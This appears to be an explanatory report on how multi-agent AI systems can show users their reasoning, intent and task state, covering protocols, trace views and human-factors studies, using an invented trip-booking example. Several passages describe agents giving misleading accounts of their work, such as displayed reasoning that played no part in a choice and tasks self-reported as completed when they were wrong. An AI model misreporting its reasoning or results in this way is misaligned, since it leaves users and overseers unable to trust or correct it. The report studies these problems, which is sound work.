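# Showing users the reasoning, intent and internal state of AI agents that work across many tools and agents

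## What an agent can show its user, and how understanding is measured

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal set by a person. It may search the web, edit files, send messages, spend money, or pass part of the work to other agents. Each request to outside software, together with the reply, is a tool call. The end user, who gave the agent its task and relies on the result, usually sees only part of this activity. They see it through a trace, a record of the run that may contain plans, tool calls, results, screenshots and reasoning text (the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer). Designers offer traces so that people can follow an agent's work and catch its mistakes. Researchers have begun to test whether people who read traces understand more and catch more mistakes, or only feel better informed.

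In an invented example, a user asks an assistant to book a trip to a three-day conference for under $900. A coordinating agent, which divides the task and combines the results, hands the flights to a flight-search agent, checks the dates with a calendar tool and pays with a payment tool. The flight-search agent returns two round trips, one for $412 that arrives the evening before the conference and one for $365 that arrives after the opening session. The coordinating agent picks the first and finds a hotel at $420 for three nights, which brings the total to $832. But it has left out $85 in hotel taxes and fees, which appear only on the last page of the hotel's booking site, so the trip will actually cost $917.

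### Reasoning, intent, task state and activations

Suppose the user looks in halfway through the run. The assistant could show its reasoning, which is its account of why it chose a flight that is $47 more expensive but lands before the opening session. It could show its intent, which is what it is about to do and why. Here, it is about to pay the airline $412 for the flight. It could also show the task state, which is the recorded condition of the run at that moment. The flight search is done, the payment is next, and the hotel step is waiting for the airline's confirmation.

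Activations are the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. A reader can't understand them without some way to interpret them. For example, a researcher might train a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate from the activations whether the model is unsure of a price. People often use "internal state" to mean the task state, but strictly speaking, only the activations are internal to the model.

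The literature divides these categories somewhat differently. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2025) developed a taxonomy of 21 considerations from a review of eleven agents that operate a screen on a person's behalf. They revised it with eight practitioners and checked it with 20 end users, who worked with a mock agent that a researcher secretly controlled. The taxonomy separates the description of an action, the reasoning behind it, the preview of the next step, the overall plan and the status of the run. None of the 21 considerations concerns activations. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) uses "intent communication" more broadly, to cover three ascending levels: the system's current condition, the logic of its decisions, and its future plans. A cleaning robot that projects its path onto the floor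 is an example of the top level.

How far a user can rely on a display depends more on where its contents came from than on how they are labelled. Some of the contents are events that software recorded, such as a payment tool's entry for a $412 charge, which exists whether or not any model mentions it. Such records can have gaps, and they can correctly show what was requested but be wrong about what happened. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use Magentic-UI, a research agent that operates a web browser. In one food order, the log listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held two, and the participant believed the log. Users also can't always tell which lines of a log are a machine's record and which are a model's description.

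The second origin is text written by the model, which supplies most plans, summaries and explanations. This text can be fluent but false or irrelevant. "I chose this flight because it arrives in time" gives a good reason, but that reason may have played no part in the choice. Experiments have found displayed reasoning that misleads in this way.

Measurements inside the model fail differently again. The number may be accurate and the name on it wrong: a probe trained to detect uncertainty about prices might respond to unfamiliar airline names, because the two went together in its training data. Related methods, which estimate which parts of an input drove a model's output, can disagree with one another about the same model, as Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*

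Two displays with the same wording can differ in reliability. "About to pay $412" might come from the model's plan, which the agent may abandon a moment later, or it might describe a request that the software is holding until the user approves it. The held request is much better evidence of what will happen.

### End users and developers

A developer who learns that the trip came to $917 wants to know which component lost the $85. To find out, the developer needs the text each agent had at each step, every request and reply, and a way to rerun the case. The traveller wants to know whether the total is under $900, whether money has left the account and whether it is too late to stop.

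Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built multi-agent systems. The interviewees wanted developers to have logs detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent knew when it made a decision. They recommended giving end users high-level summaries, a plain statement of what the system cannot do, and interfaces such as a group chat or a flow diagram. One interviewee thought it was too early to aim transparency at end users at all. All 13 were builders, so their views on what other people need are partly second-hand.

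For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 end users, 94 builders and 56 policymakers. Of the end users, 28% said that current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders. Only 29% of end users knew of system cards, the documents in which developers describe a system's tests and limits, compared with 73% of builders. For a low-stakes query, 72% of end users and 48% of builders put sources among the three most useful features. The share of end users who chose a statement of the system's limits rose from 12% for the low-stakes query to 44% for a query about health. The survey covered generative AI in general, and an agent that can spend money raises further questions, such as whether the user can undo an action.

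Giving end users more of what developers already have would not by itself meet their needs. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people who were new to agents use two commercial ones, Operator and Manus, on tasks that included planning a three-day holiday with flights and lodging. Participants were generally able to finish the tasks, but the amount of communication overwhelmed them, and they had to trust the agents before they had seen grounds to do so.

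### What the experiments measure

Comprehension is how correctly a user can answer questions about what the agent did, such as "Did the $832 include hotel taxes?", when the answers are checked against the record. Experimenters who study simpler systems often ask people to predict the system's next decision instead, assuming that someone who understands a rule can apply it. The two kinds of test can give different results. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 200 people tried to predict how a simulated AI would classify line charts, using highlighting that marked the part of the chart it had used. Of the 23 people who saw fully correct highlighting and predicted at least 80% of the test cases correctly, only 12 could name the rule.

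Error detection is the share of wrong results that a user rejects. It means little without the share of right results that the same user accepts, because a person who rejects every result will catch every error. Overreliance is accepting an agent's output when it is wrong. Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. For example, someone who feels 80% sure of each of ten judgements and gets eight right is well calibrated.

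Self-rated understanding comes from questionnaire items such as "I understand how the system works". It is easy to collect but a poor substitute for a test. Baer and colleagues studied a classifier of line charts and varied how much of the highlighting was correct. With fully correct highlighting, people predicted 69% of decisions on average, and 59% of them agreed that they understood the AI. When only 55% of the highlighting was correct, the lowest level tested, they predicted 53% of decisions, barely better than guessing, yet 37% still agreed. Averaged over all conditions, ratings and test accuracy correlated at no more than 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match. A line-chart classifier is very different from an agent that books travel, but *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes a similar gap. Users were satisfied with "placebic" explanations, which have the form of an explanation but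 no useful content, and their satisfaction correlated only weakly with their test results.

Trust is the user's willingness to depend on the agent. It differs from understanding, since an explanation can make people trust a system more without teaching them how it works. More trust is an improvement only where the agent deserves it, so a rise in trust is not enough to show that a display helps.

Workload is the effort a task demands of the person. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. People rate a task on six scales (mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration), and a weighted average gives the score. Many researchers skip the weights and use the plain average, known as the raw TLX. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues,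 2025) advises caution. It reports widespread faults in how studies of human-computer interaction administer and analyse the questionnaire. Its own experiment found little evidence that the TLX agreed with a rival workload questionnaire or picked up the differences such studies care about. A small change in TLX score is therefore weak evidence that a display is easier to use, and the time people take is a useful second measure.

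### Effect sizes, and a worked example

Experiments use different scales, so researchers often convert their results to a standard unit. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

In small samples d tends to come out too large. Hedges' g corrects for this. With n₁ and n₂ people in the two groups, *Current Research and Statistical Practices in Sport Science* gives the formula as

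g = d × (1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9))

By convention, a d or g of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty around such an estimate. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value (Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues, 2025, *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*). An interval for d or g that includes zero is compatible with no effect.

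In the trip example, suppose twenty people see only the finished booking and another twenty also see a trace. Each person judges two trips, one that really costs less than $900 and one whose total leaves out the hotel taxes. The numbers are made up.

| Measure | Booking only | Booking and trace |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Wrong bookings rejected | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
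| Right bookings accepted | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Average confidence | 65% | 80% |

If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the gain in self-rated understanding is d = 0.8, or g = 0.78, with an interval from roughly 0.15 to 1.4, which is close to a large effect. Yet both groups are right in 25 of 40 judgements, or 62.5%. The first group's confidence roughly matches its accuracy, while the second group's is 17.5 points too high. This happens because the trace contains a sensible reason for the flight, a calendar check and a receipt, which are all true and easy to follow but have no bearing on the taxes.

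The flat result doesn't show that the trace made no difference. With groups this small, the interval for the difference in errors caught runs from about 30 percentage points worse to 30 points better. Baer and colleagues dealt with the same problem by choosing the smallest loss of accuracy they would call meaningful, two extra mistakes in twenty trials, and testing whether they could rule out a loss that large.

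A study of a real agent found a pattern similar to the invented one. In the last of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people judge answers from Magentic-UI, some shown with its ordinary trace and some with a redesigned one. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the redesigned one (g = 0.18, interval −0.52 to 0.94). The published figures imply that people rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new design, at 4.8 compared with 3.6 on a seven-point scale (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). With only 12 participants, both intervals are wide, and the second only just excludes zero.

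### The main views on what to show

Designers and researchers disagree about what the traveller should see. Some favour a full, live account of every plan, reason and tool call, so that the user can step in before the payment goes through. Others would start with a short summary, such as "flight chosen, payment next, hotel waiting", and let the user ask for the detail. Advocates of visual cues would replace much of the text with icons, colours, highlights and movement, which a person can take in at a glance. Others would focus on the result instead of the process and check the booking against the user's requirements, so that "under $900, taxes included" has its own line even if the agent's account never mentions taxes. Some researchers would also show measurements of the model itself, such as an estimate of its uncertainty about the price, because these do not depend on what the model writes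 about its own work.

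## How the work of many tools and agents reaches one screen

These displays can only show what some program has recorded and passed on. The trip example involves at least three programs: the coordinating agent, the flight-search agent and the payment tool. They may run on different companies' computers, and none has a complete record. Getting their work onto one screen takes five steps. Each program records what it does as events. Identifiers link the events, so that software can trace a tool call back to the request that prompted it. The agent and the screen keep matching copies of the task state. The interface then groups related events, and finally it draws them.

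Several open protocols cover parts of this work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate a task to another, and the Agent-User Interaction protocol (AG-UI) carries an agent's activity to the user's application. Developers can combine them. For example, Amazon's hosting service for agents already supported MCP and A2A when it added AG-UI in March 2026 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports the AG-UI protocol*, 2026). OpenTelemetry is an older standard for recording what any kind of software does, mainly to help developers find faults.

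### Recording events

An event is a short record that something happened, such as a run starting or a tool replying. An application that uses AG-UI sends one request and gets back what AG-UI describes as "one ordered stream of typed events".

A single tool call normally produces at least four of these events, according to AG-UI's *Events*. `TOOL_CALL_START` names the tool and gives the call an identifier. `TOOL_CALL_ARGS` contains the details of the request, such as the amount of $412, often in several pieces. `TOOL_CALL_END` means the agent has finished writing its request, and `TOOL_CALL_RESULT` contains the tool's reply. The payment may still be under way when `TOOL_CALL_END` arrives, so showing a tick at that point would be premature.

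Failed calls are hard to show in AG-UI 1.0, the current release, because a streamed result has no field that marks it as a failure. The application has to infer the failure from the text of the reply or wait for a later snapshot of all the messages. AG-UI's *Key Changes* lists an error field among the additions in the draft of version 1.1, but cautions that a missing error does not prove the call succeeded.

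Separate events carry the visible part of an agent's reasoning, which may be only a summary. The full text can accompany it in encrypted form. The application stores the encrypted text and returns it on a later turn but can't read it, so it can't show users the full reasoning.

### Linking a tool call to the request behind it

OpenTelemetry's basic record is the span, which covers one piece of work from start to finish. A span has a name, start and end times, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, the piece of work that set it off. Every span in a run also carries the same trace identifier. OpenTelemetry's *Overview* calls the whole set of linked spans a "trace", whether or not anyone looks at it.

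Suppose the flight-search agent asks an airline fare service for prices. The parent of that request is the flight search, and the parent of the flight search is the run that began when the traveller typed the task, which has no parent. Software finds out on whose behalf a program made a call by following the parent identifiers upwards until it reaches a span that has none. If an agent makes the same call twice, the two spans share a name but have different identifiers, so software can tell the retry from the first attempt.

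This works only if the identifiers are sent with the request. When the coordinating agent calls the payment tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), it can put the trace identifier and its own span identifier into a field named `traceparent`. The payment tool reads the field and records the coordinating agent's span as the parent of its own. MCP uses the bare name because a variant such as `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` would break the link.

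Many systems don't make the link. Langfuse, whose software displays agents' traces to developers, notes that the two sides of an MCP call produce separate traces by default. The payment tool might then record a $412 charge correctly, but nothing would connect that record to the traveller's request. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also defines standard spans for the start of an agent, a workflow or a tool. But OpenTelemetry still labels these conventions "Development", and older software may keep using earlier versions.

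### Keeping a shared state

The screen also needs to show how things stand now, and it would be slow to work that out by replaying every event. With AG-UI, the agent's side sends a full copy of the task state, which is a snapshot, and afterwards sends only the changes. Halfway through the trip run, a `STATE_SNAPSHOT` event might contain:

```json
{"search": "done", "payment": "next", "hotel": "waiting", "spent": 0}
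```

After the payment, a `STATE_DELTA` event carries two edits in JSON Patch, a standard format for describing changes to structured data:

```json
[{"op": "replace", "path": "/payment", "value": "done"},
 {"op": "replace", "path": "/spent", "value": 412}]
```

The application makes these edits to its own copy. When another snapshot arrives, it replaces that copy with the new snapshot.

AG-UI's *Snapshots and Deltas* requires the application to apply all the edits in a delta or none of them. Suppose the delta above had a third edit, to replace `/hotel/name`. In the screen's copy, `hotel` is the word "waiting", which has no name inside it to replace. The third edit fails, so the application applies none of the three. The agent's copy now has $412 spent, while the screen still shows $0 and a payment that has yet to happen. The application must issue a warning but doesn't have to show it to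 the user, and the two copies can disagree until the next snapshot.

The developer decides what goes into AG-UI's *State*. The entry `"payment": "done"` is only as reliable as whatever wrote it, which might be code that checked a receipt or a model describing its own progress. The whole run shares one state, so if the flight-search agent and a hotel agent both write to a field named `status`, the later value replaces the earlier one.

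### Progress messages and task states

Tools can report their progress. In MCP, the agent's software attaches a `progressToken` to its request. The tool's server may then send messages with a `progress` number and, optionally, a `total` and a line of text. Model Context Protocol's *Progress* (2026) gives an example with a progress of 50, a total of 100 and the text "Reticulating splines...". Nothing in the protocol ensures that the number or text reflects real work.

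The server may also send no progress messages, so a bar that doesn't move might mean that the tool is stuck, or only that it doesn't report progress. If the server does send messages, the progress number in each must be higher than the last. If a flight search reaches 80% and has to start again, the server can't send 10%, so the user sees a bar that stays at 80% or creeps upwards from there.

Model Context Protocol (2026) announced an official extension for longer jobs in July. The server returns a task identifier, and the agent's software uses `tasks/get` to check the task's status. The same release changed how a tool asks for consent during a call. The server returns an `input_required` result containing its question, and the agent's software repeats the call with the answer attached. A payment tool could use this to hold the $412 until the traveller agrees.

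When one agent delegates a task to another through A2A, most of what it learns before the task ends is the task's state. Version 1.0 of the protocol, which its maintainers froze in March 2026, has nine task states (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). Each state's name in the specification begins with `TASK_STATE_`. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| State | Kind | What it might mean for the flight search |
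|---|---|---|
| `SUBMITTED` | Active | The agent has acknowledged the task |
| `WORKING` | Active | It is searching |
| `INPUT_REQUIRED` | Interrupted | It needs to know if an evening arrival is acceptable |
| `AUTH_REQUIRED` | Interrupted | It needs access to the traveller's airline account |
| `COMPLETED` | Terminal | It has returned flights |
| `FAILED` | Terminal | It stopped because of an error |
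| `CANCELED` | Terminal | The traveller stopped the search |
| `REJECTED` | Terminal | The agent declined the task |
| `UNSPECIFIED` | None | The state is unknown |

Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines `COMPLETED` to mean that a task "has finished successfully", but the outside agent reports that success itself. The agent could return flights for the wrong week and still mark the task `COMPLETED`.

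A coordinating agent can follow a task by asking repeatedly, by keeping a connection open for updates, or by giving the outside agent a web address to notify. If it asks every 30 seconds, it can miss a state that lasts only ten seconds. Ghumare points out that, by default, the call that sends a task does not return until the task has ended or needs something. The screen might then have nothing new to show during a twenty-minute search.

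### Grouping the events of parallel agents

When several agents work at the same time, their events arrive mixed together. AG-UI's *Subagents* gives the example of three research agents whose output reaches the screen as "one undifferentiated wall of text". To prevent this, AG-UI can tag each event with a `subagentRunId`, which identifies the delegated job that produced it. An event without a tag belongs to the coordinating agent. `parentSubagentRunId` records which subagent started which, so the interface can nest them.

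The tag identifies one job, so if the coordinating agent consults the flight-search agent twice, the interface gets two tags and may draw two groups. A reader could mistake these for two different agents unless both groups also show the agent's name. Monitoring tools built on OpenTelemetry group spans in a similar way. Honeycomb, for example, requires a conversation identifier and an agent name on every span.

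Some fields in AG-UI are unsuitable for grouping, although they look suitable. Developers can mark phases of a run as "steps", such as "search" and "payment", but steps can overlap. AG-UI's *Runs and Steps* describes a step as a label "not a container", so it is a mistake to draw everything that arrives during a step as part of it. The field `parentRunId` is worse, because AG-UI's pages define it in two ways. *Events* defines it as an earlier run in the same conversation, while *Runs and Steps* defines it as the run that started the current one. If an interface used the second definition and the agent's developer used the first, the traveller's follow-up question would appear as a job that one agent had given another.

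### The trip as a log

The invented log below covers the trip run up to the payment for the flight. It lists ten events from three sources in the order they reached the screen. All ten carry the same trace identifier, and the "ID" column gives the span each event belongs to.

| No. | Arrived | Source | Event | ID | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:00 | Coordinating agent | Starts the run: book a trip under $900 | A | none |
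| 2 | 0:02 | Coordinating agent | Hands over the flight search | B | A |
| 3 | 0:04 | Coordinating agent | Gets the calendar tool's reply: dates free | C | A |
| 4 | 0:15 | Flight-search agent | Gets 14 round trips from a fare service | D | B |
| 5 | 0:21 | Flight-search agent | Returns two flights, $412 and $365 | B | A |
| 6 | 0:25 | Coordinating agent | Requests payment of $412 for order 118 | E | A |
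| 7 | 0:32 | Coordinating agent | Loses the connection and marks the request as failed | E | A |
| 8 | 0:33 | Coordinating agent | Requests payment for order 118 again | F | A |
| 9 | 0:35 | Payment tool | Replies that order 118 is already paid, with a receipt for $412 | G | F |
| 10 | 0:41 | Payment tool | Reports that it charged $412 for order 118 at 0:27 | H | E |

Event 7 is the failed call. The payment tool had charged the card at 0:27, but the connection broke before its reply arrived. Since July 2026, a broken connection loses the request for good, and the agent's software must send it again under a new request identifier, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The payment tool therefore can't use the request identifier to recognise the repeat, so in this example it checks the order number. A tool without such a check could have charged the traveller $824.

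Event 10 is the payment tool's own record of the first charge. It arrived late because programs often collect their spans and send them in batches. Without its link to request E, it would look like a charge for something else.

### Three views of the same log

A **status line** shows one short message at a time. If it always shows the newest event, the traveller sees "Payment failed" at 0:32, "Flight paid, $412" at 0:35 and "$412 charged" at 0:41. The first message is wrong about the money, and the last looks like a second charge. Someone who looks only at 0:50 can't tell that anything went wrong earlier. A line based on the shared state could stay at "Flight paid, $412" after 0:35 if the developer had written code to recognise that the late record describes the same charge.

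A **timeline** shows when each piece of work took place:

```
                  0:00      0:10      0:20      0:30      0:40
Flight search       ===================
Calendar check        =
Payment request 1                          =======x
Payment request 2                                  ==
$412 charged                                 *
```

The timeline places the charge at 0:27, when it happened. This is accurate, but it makes the coordinating agent appear to pay again six seconds after a charge had gone through, when no report of that charge had yet reached its side. If the timeline used the times at which events arrived, the charge would move to 0:41, after the second request, and a reader could conclude that the second request had caused it. The display needs both times to show what happened, but AG-UI makes even one timestamp optional. Clocks on different computers can also disagree.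 If the payment tool's clock were three seconds slow, the charge would appear at 0:24, before anyone had requested it.

A **tree** follows the parent identifiers:

```
Book a trip under $900
├── Flight search: done
│   └── Fare service: 14 round trips
├── Calendar check: done
├── Payment request 1: failed
│   └── $412 charged at 0:27
└── Payment request 2: done
    └── Already paid, receipt for $412
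```

The tree puts the late record under the request that caused it and makes it easier to see that there was only one charge. But it doesn't show that the calendar check took place during the flight search, or that the charge was reported last. Many interfaces also collapse the lower branches of a tree to save space, which here would hide the charge and leave only "Payment request 1: failed" and "Payment request 2: done". Those two lines suggest that the money moved on the second attempt. If the payment tool had ignored the `traceparent` field, the charge would be missing from the tree.

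Each view leaves out something different, so some interfaces offer several. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) shows one run as a feed of actions, a timeline, a technical log and a console, with helper agents beside the main one. Eight people answered questions about recorded runs, such as how long the agent spent on each part of a task, using AgentGUI for one run and the agent's own dashboard for another. Both contained the same kinds of information, so the comparison mostly tested how it was arranged. With AgentGUI, people took an average of 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and got 93% right instead of 80%, although one of the dashboard scores was unusually low. The study tested looking things up, since participants knew what to look for and had guidance on where to find it. The results may not apply to a traveller who wants to know if anything has gone wrong but has no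 specific questions to answer.

### Where information is lost

An outside agent may return only its result. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* aims to let agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state, so companies can offer an agent without revealing how it works. If the flight-search agent belonged to a company that kept its workings private, event 4 would disappear from the log. The traveller would see two flights, and no display of the remaining events could show that there had been 14 or how the agent had narrowed them down.

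Something similar can happen within one company's product. OpenAI offers developers a feature that lets one agent delegate to several others at once, each with its own context (the text it is working from). The record contains only what these agents send back, unless the developer collects events from each of them. Agents may also exchange information through channels that no one records.

Software loses information when it forces parallel work into one sequence. When an AG-UI application connects to an agent built on an older version, it removes the tags for helper agents, including any that came from a newer program further back. AG-UI's documentation also describes a fault in one Microsoft-based version, which merges two helpers' consecutive tool calls into a single message and keeps only the first helper's name. The traveller would then see a hotel search under the flight-search agent's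 name. This error is harder to notice than a missing name because the display looks complete.

AG-UI's rules also require the application to reject events that arrive after a run has ended, except a report that the run failed or the start of a new run. If the trip run had ended at 0:38, the record of the charge would have arrived three seconds later and never been shown. Because a failure can still be reported after a run ends, an interface may have to retract a "Done" it has already shown.

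The last gap is information that a service holds and the interface can't read. MCP's July revision removed sessions between an agent and a tool. A server that has to store something, such as a half-finished hotel booking, now gives the agent a reference to it, which the agent sends back with its next call. The log might show that the agent sent "booking 7731", while the room, price and fees stay on the hotel's server. The log may not match the server's data, just as the log didn't match the cart in the food order that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed.

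The hotel taxes are missing for the same reason, since no agent opens the page that lists them. When the hotel step runs, its events will record the total without taxes, and the status line, timeline and tree will all show that total. The traveller could read every event without learning that the trip is over budget. To show the right total, some program has to fetch the final price from the hotel before the agent books.

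## The case for a full, live account of plans, reasoning and actions

A traveller can stop a payment only if they learn of it before the money moves. In the logged trip, the flight search returned two flights at 0:21, and the coordinating agent requested the $412 payment four seconds later. Even an accurate message at 0:35 would have come too late, and the traveller would have had to ask the airline for a refund. The case for a full, live account starts from the fact that people can correct only what they can see, and need advance notice of actions that can't be undone.

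The user also knows things that the agent doesn't. The assistant chose the $412 flight because it lands before the opening session. A traveller who didn't care about the opening session, and read that reason in time, could switch to the $365 flight. The trip would then cost $870 including hotel taxes, which is within the budget, even if nobody had noticed the taxes. A message that said only "Flight chosen, $412" would have given the traveller no reason to object. The argument for leaving nothing out is that a designer can't predict which detail will matter to a particular user.

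A plan can also reveal a missing step. In the trip plan, the agent pays for the flight before anyone knows the final price of the hotel. Someone who saw the plan at the start could tell the agent to get both final prices first.

### A model from research on uncrewed vehicles

This view developed in military research on people who supervise uncrewed vehicles. An operator may be responsible for several vehicles while software plans their routes, and must decide whether to overrule the software. Earlier studies had found that operators sometimes doubted the software's actions because they couldn't tell what it was doing or why.

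Chen, Procci and colleagues, mainly at the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed the SAT model in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). It describes what an agent's operator needs to see. The model draws on Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. For each of these steps, the SAT model has a matching level of information about the agent.

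| Level | What the display shows | Example from the trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals and proposed actions | "Next: pay the airline $412" |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "Costs $47 more but lands before the opening session" |
| 3 | Its projections, chance of success and uncertainty | "Expected total $832, hotel taxes not confirmed" |

Only the level 3 entry would alert the traveller to the taxes. Chen and colleagues suggested that levels 1 and 3 might be enough for an operator when time is short.

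A good display should make people trust an unreliable agent less, so Chen and colleagues did not expect more information to increase trust in every case. They wanted operators to accept the agent's proposals when they are right and override them when they are wrong. The rates at which operators do each also define error detection. They expected workload to rise because operators would have more to read.

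### The experiment by Mercado and colleagues

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model on people playing the operator of a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent.

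The simplest display showed only the plan. The next added the agent's reasons, in a text box and in a wheel whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest added uncertainty, using see-through wedges and notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) gives the rates for the two fuller displays and their gains over the simplest one. The first row below is derived from these figures.

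| Display | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

At these rates, a person would make about 2.6 mistakes in eight missions with the plan alone and 1.1 with the fullest display. The reasons helped people both accept right plans and reject wrong ones. The uncertainty notes did not significantly change how often people accepted right plans, but they raised the rate at which people rejected wrong ones by 14 percentage points. Neither workload nor response time increased.

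These results strongly support the view, but the conditions favoured it. The supporting information on the screen was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, whereas a language model's stated reasons are not guaranteed to be. Participants had also received the messages that the agent had failed to take into account, so they could compare those messages with what was on the screen. A display of the agent's reasons works best for someone who already has the facts to check them against. The traveller lacks those facts, having never seen the last page of the hotel's booking site.

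### What later studies found

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews several follow-ups from the Army's research programme. Stowers and colleagues ran a close variant of Mercado's experiment. People again performed best with the fullest display, but this time they took longer to decide. In another experiment, participants monitored a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers, and answered questions about it when the simulation paused. They understood the robot's reasons and predicted its next state better when the display added the robot's own predictions to its reasons. Also showing the robot's uncertainty brought no further gain.

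Adding one detail to an explanation can cancel its benefit. RoboLeader, an agent in the same programme, recommended route changes for a convoy. In the first of two experiments, people who saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, accepted fewer bad recommendations than people who saw only the recommendation. When the message also gave the age of the report ("1 hour"), performance was about the same as with no reason. The researchers suspected that people found the time hard to interpret, since fog reported an hour ago may have lifted.

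Across five studies of this kind, Bhaskara found that giving reasons generally improved performance, but adding further information did not reliably improve it more. The three studies that measured workload found no change. Broader research on AI explanations is less consistent about workload. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) cites studies in which explanations lowered workload, raised it, or had little effect.

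Pooled analyses also differ on performance. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled their own group's experiments, which all used a similar vehicle task, and found that fuller displays made people more accurate and faster, and lowered their perceived workload. But in the two new experiments reported in the same paper, the fuller display made people faster without making them more accurate. In the first, 73 students each judged 150 recommendations, 20% of which were wrong.

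Other experiments with vehicle tasks suggest why the results vary. Some found clear benefits, as in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, where the fuller display improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust. But in *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), only participants who scored higher on a measure of attention became more accurate. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* found that additional information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), people with the fuller display checked the agent's advice less and were no more accurate, perhaps because they treated the reasons as a substitute for checking.

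Time pressure is a particular problem for a live display. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* describes an experiment in which people had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. They were less accurate with 12 seconds, and a fuller display helped but did not make up for the lost time. An agent that pays for a flight four seconds after choosing it gives its user far less time, so showing the action live is of little use unless the agent also waits.

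### How Magentic-UI applies the view

Microsoft's Magentic-UI first proposes a plan as a list of steps, which the user can edit before any work begins. While the agent works, the user can watch its browser live and take over if something looks wrong. The text describing each step links to a screenshot, so the user can compare the agent's description with the page. The agent stops and asks for approval before taking an action it classes as irreversible, such as a purchase.

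An editable plan lets the user and the agent inform each other. The 2018 review of the Army experiments also called for this two-way exchange, because the person may know that one of the agent's constraints doesn't matter. If the agent lists "arrive before the opening session" as a requirement, for example, the traveller can delete it.

In the SAT model, the plan and the approval requests show level 1 information, and the step text can supply some of level 2. None of the four features provides a forecast or an estimate of uncertainty, the level 3 information that helped Mercado's participants reject wrong plans. A user could approve every step of the hotel booking without seeing any sign that the price was incomplete.

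People also don't always use the evidence in front of them. In the food order that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed, the participant believed the log even though the browser contradicted it.

### An in-car assistant that reports each step

A running commentary might be most distracting for someone who is busy with something else. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 45 people from a car company, who sat in a mock-up car and made requests to a voice assistant. One request was to drive to a contact whose address was in an email, adding a charging stop if the battery would otherwise run low.

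Each participant completed eight tasks. In four of them, the assistant showed a message that it was planning and then said nothing until its final answer. In the other four, it reported its planned steps and interim results about every five seconds, aloud and on a screen. Half the tasks had three steps and took 26 seconds, and half had six steps and took 45 seconds. Participants did half of all the tasks while keeping a simulated car in its lane.

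Both versions finished at the same moment, but people thought the one with updates was faster. They rated its speed 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for the silent version (d_z = 1.01, where d_z is a form of Cohen's d for comparing the same people under two conditions). Trust was about 0.3 points higher with updates, also on a seven-point scale (d_z = 0.38, interval for the difference 0.01 to 0.60).

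Workload fell by about 4 points out of 100 with the updates (d_z = −0.26, interval for the difference −8.5 to −0.4), mainly because people felt less frustrated. The researchers had predicted an increase. Mental demand and time pressure did not differ significantly between the two versions. In interviews, some participants said small updates were easier to take in than one long answer at the end.

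Some of the benefit may have come from hearing anything during the wait. The researchers left out a version that said only "working on it", although they note that earlier studies found that such cues make waits feel shorter. The assistant followed a script, and the researchers did not test whether people understood what it had done or would notice a mistake.

### Why users want less detail over time

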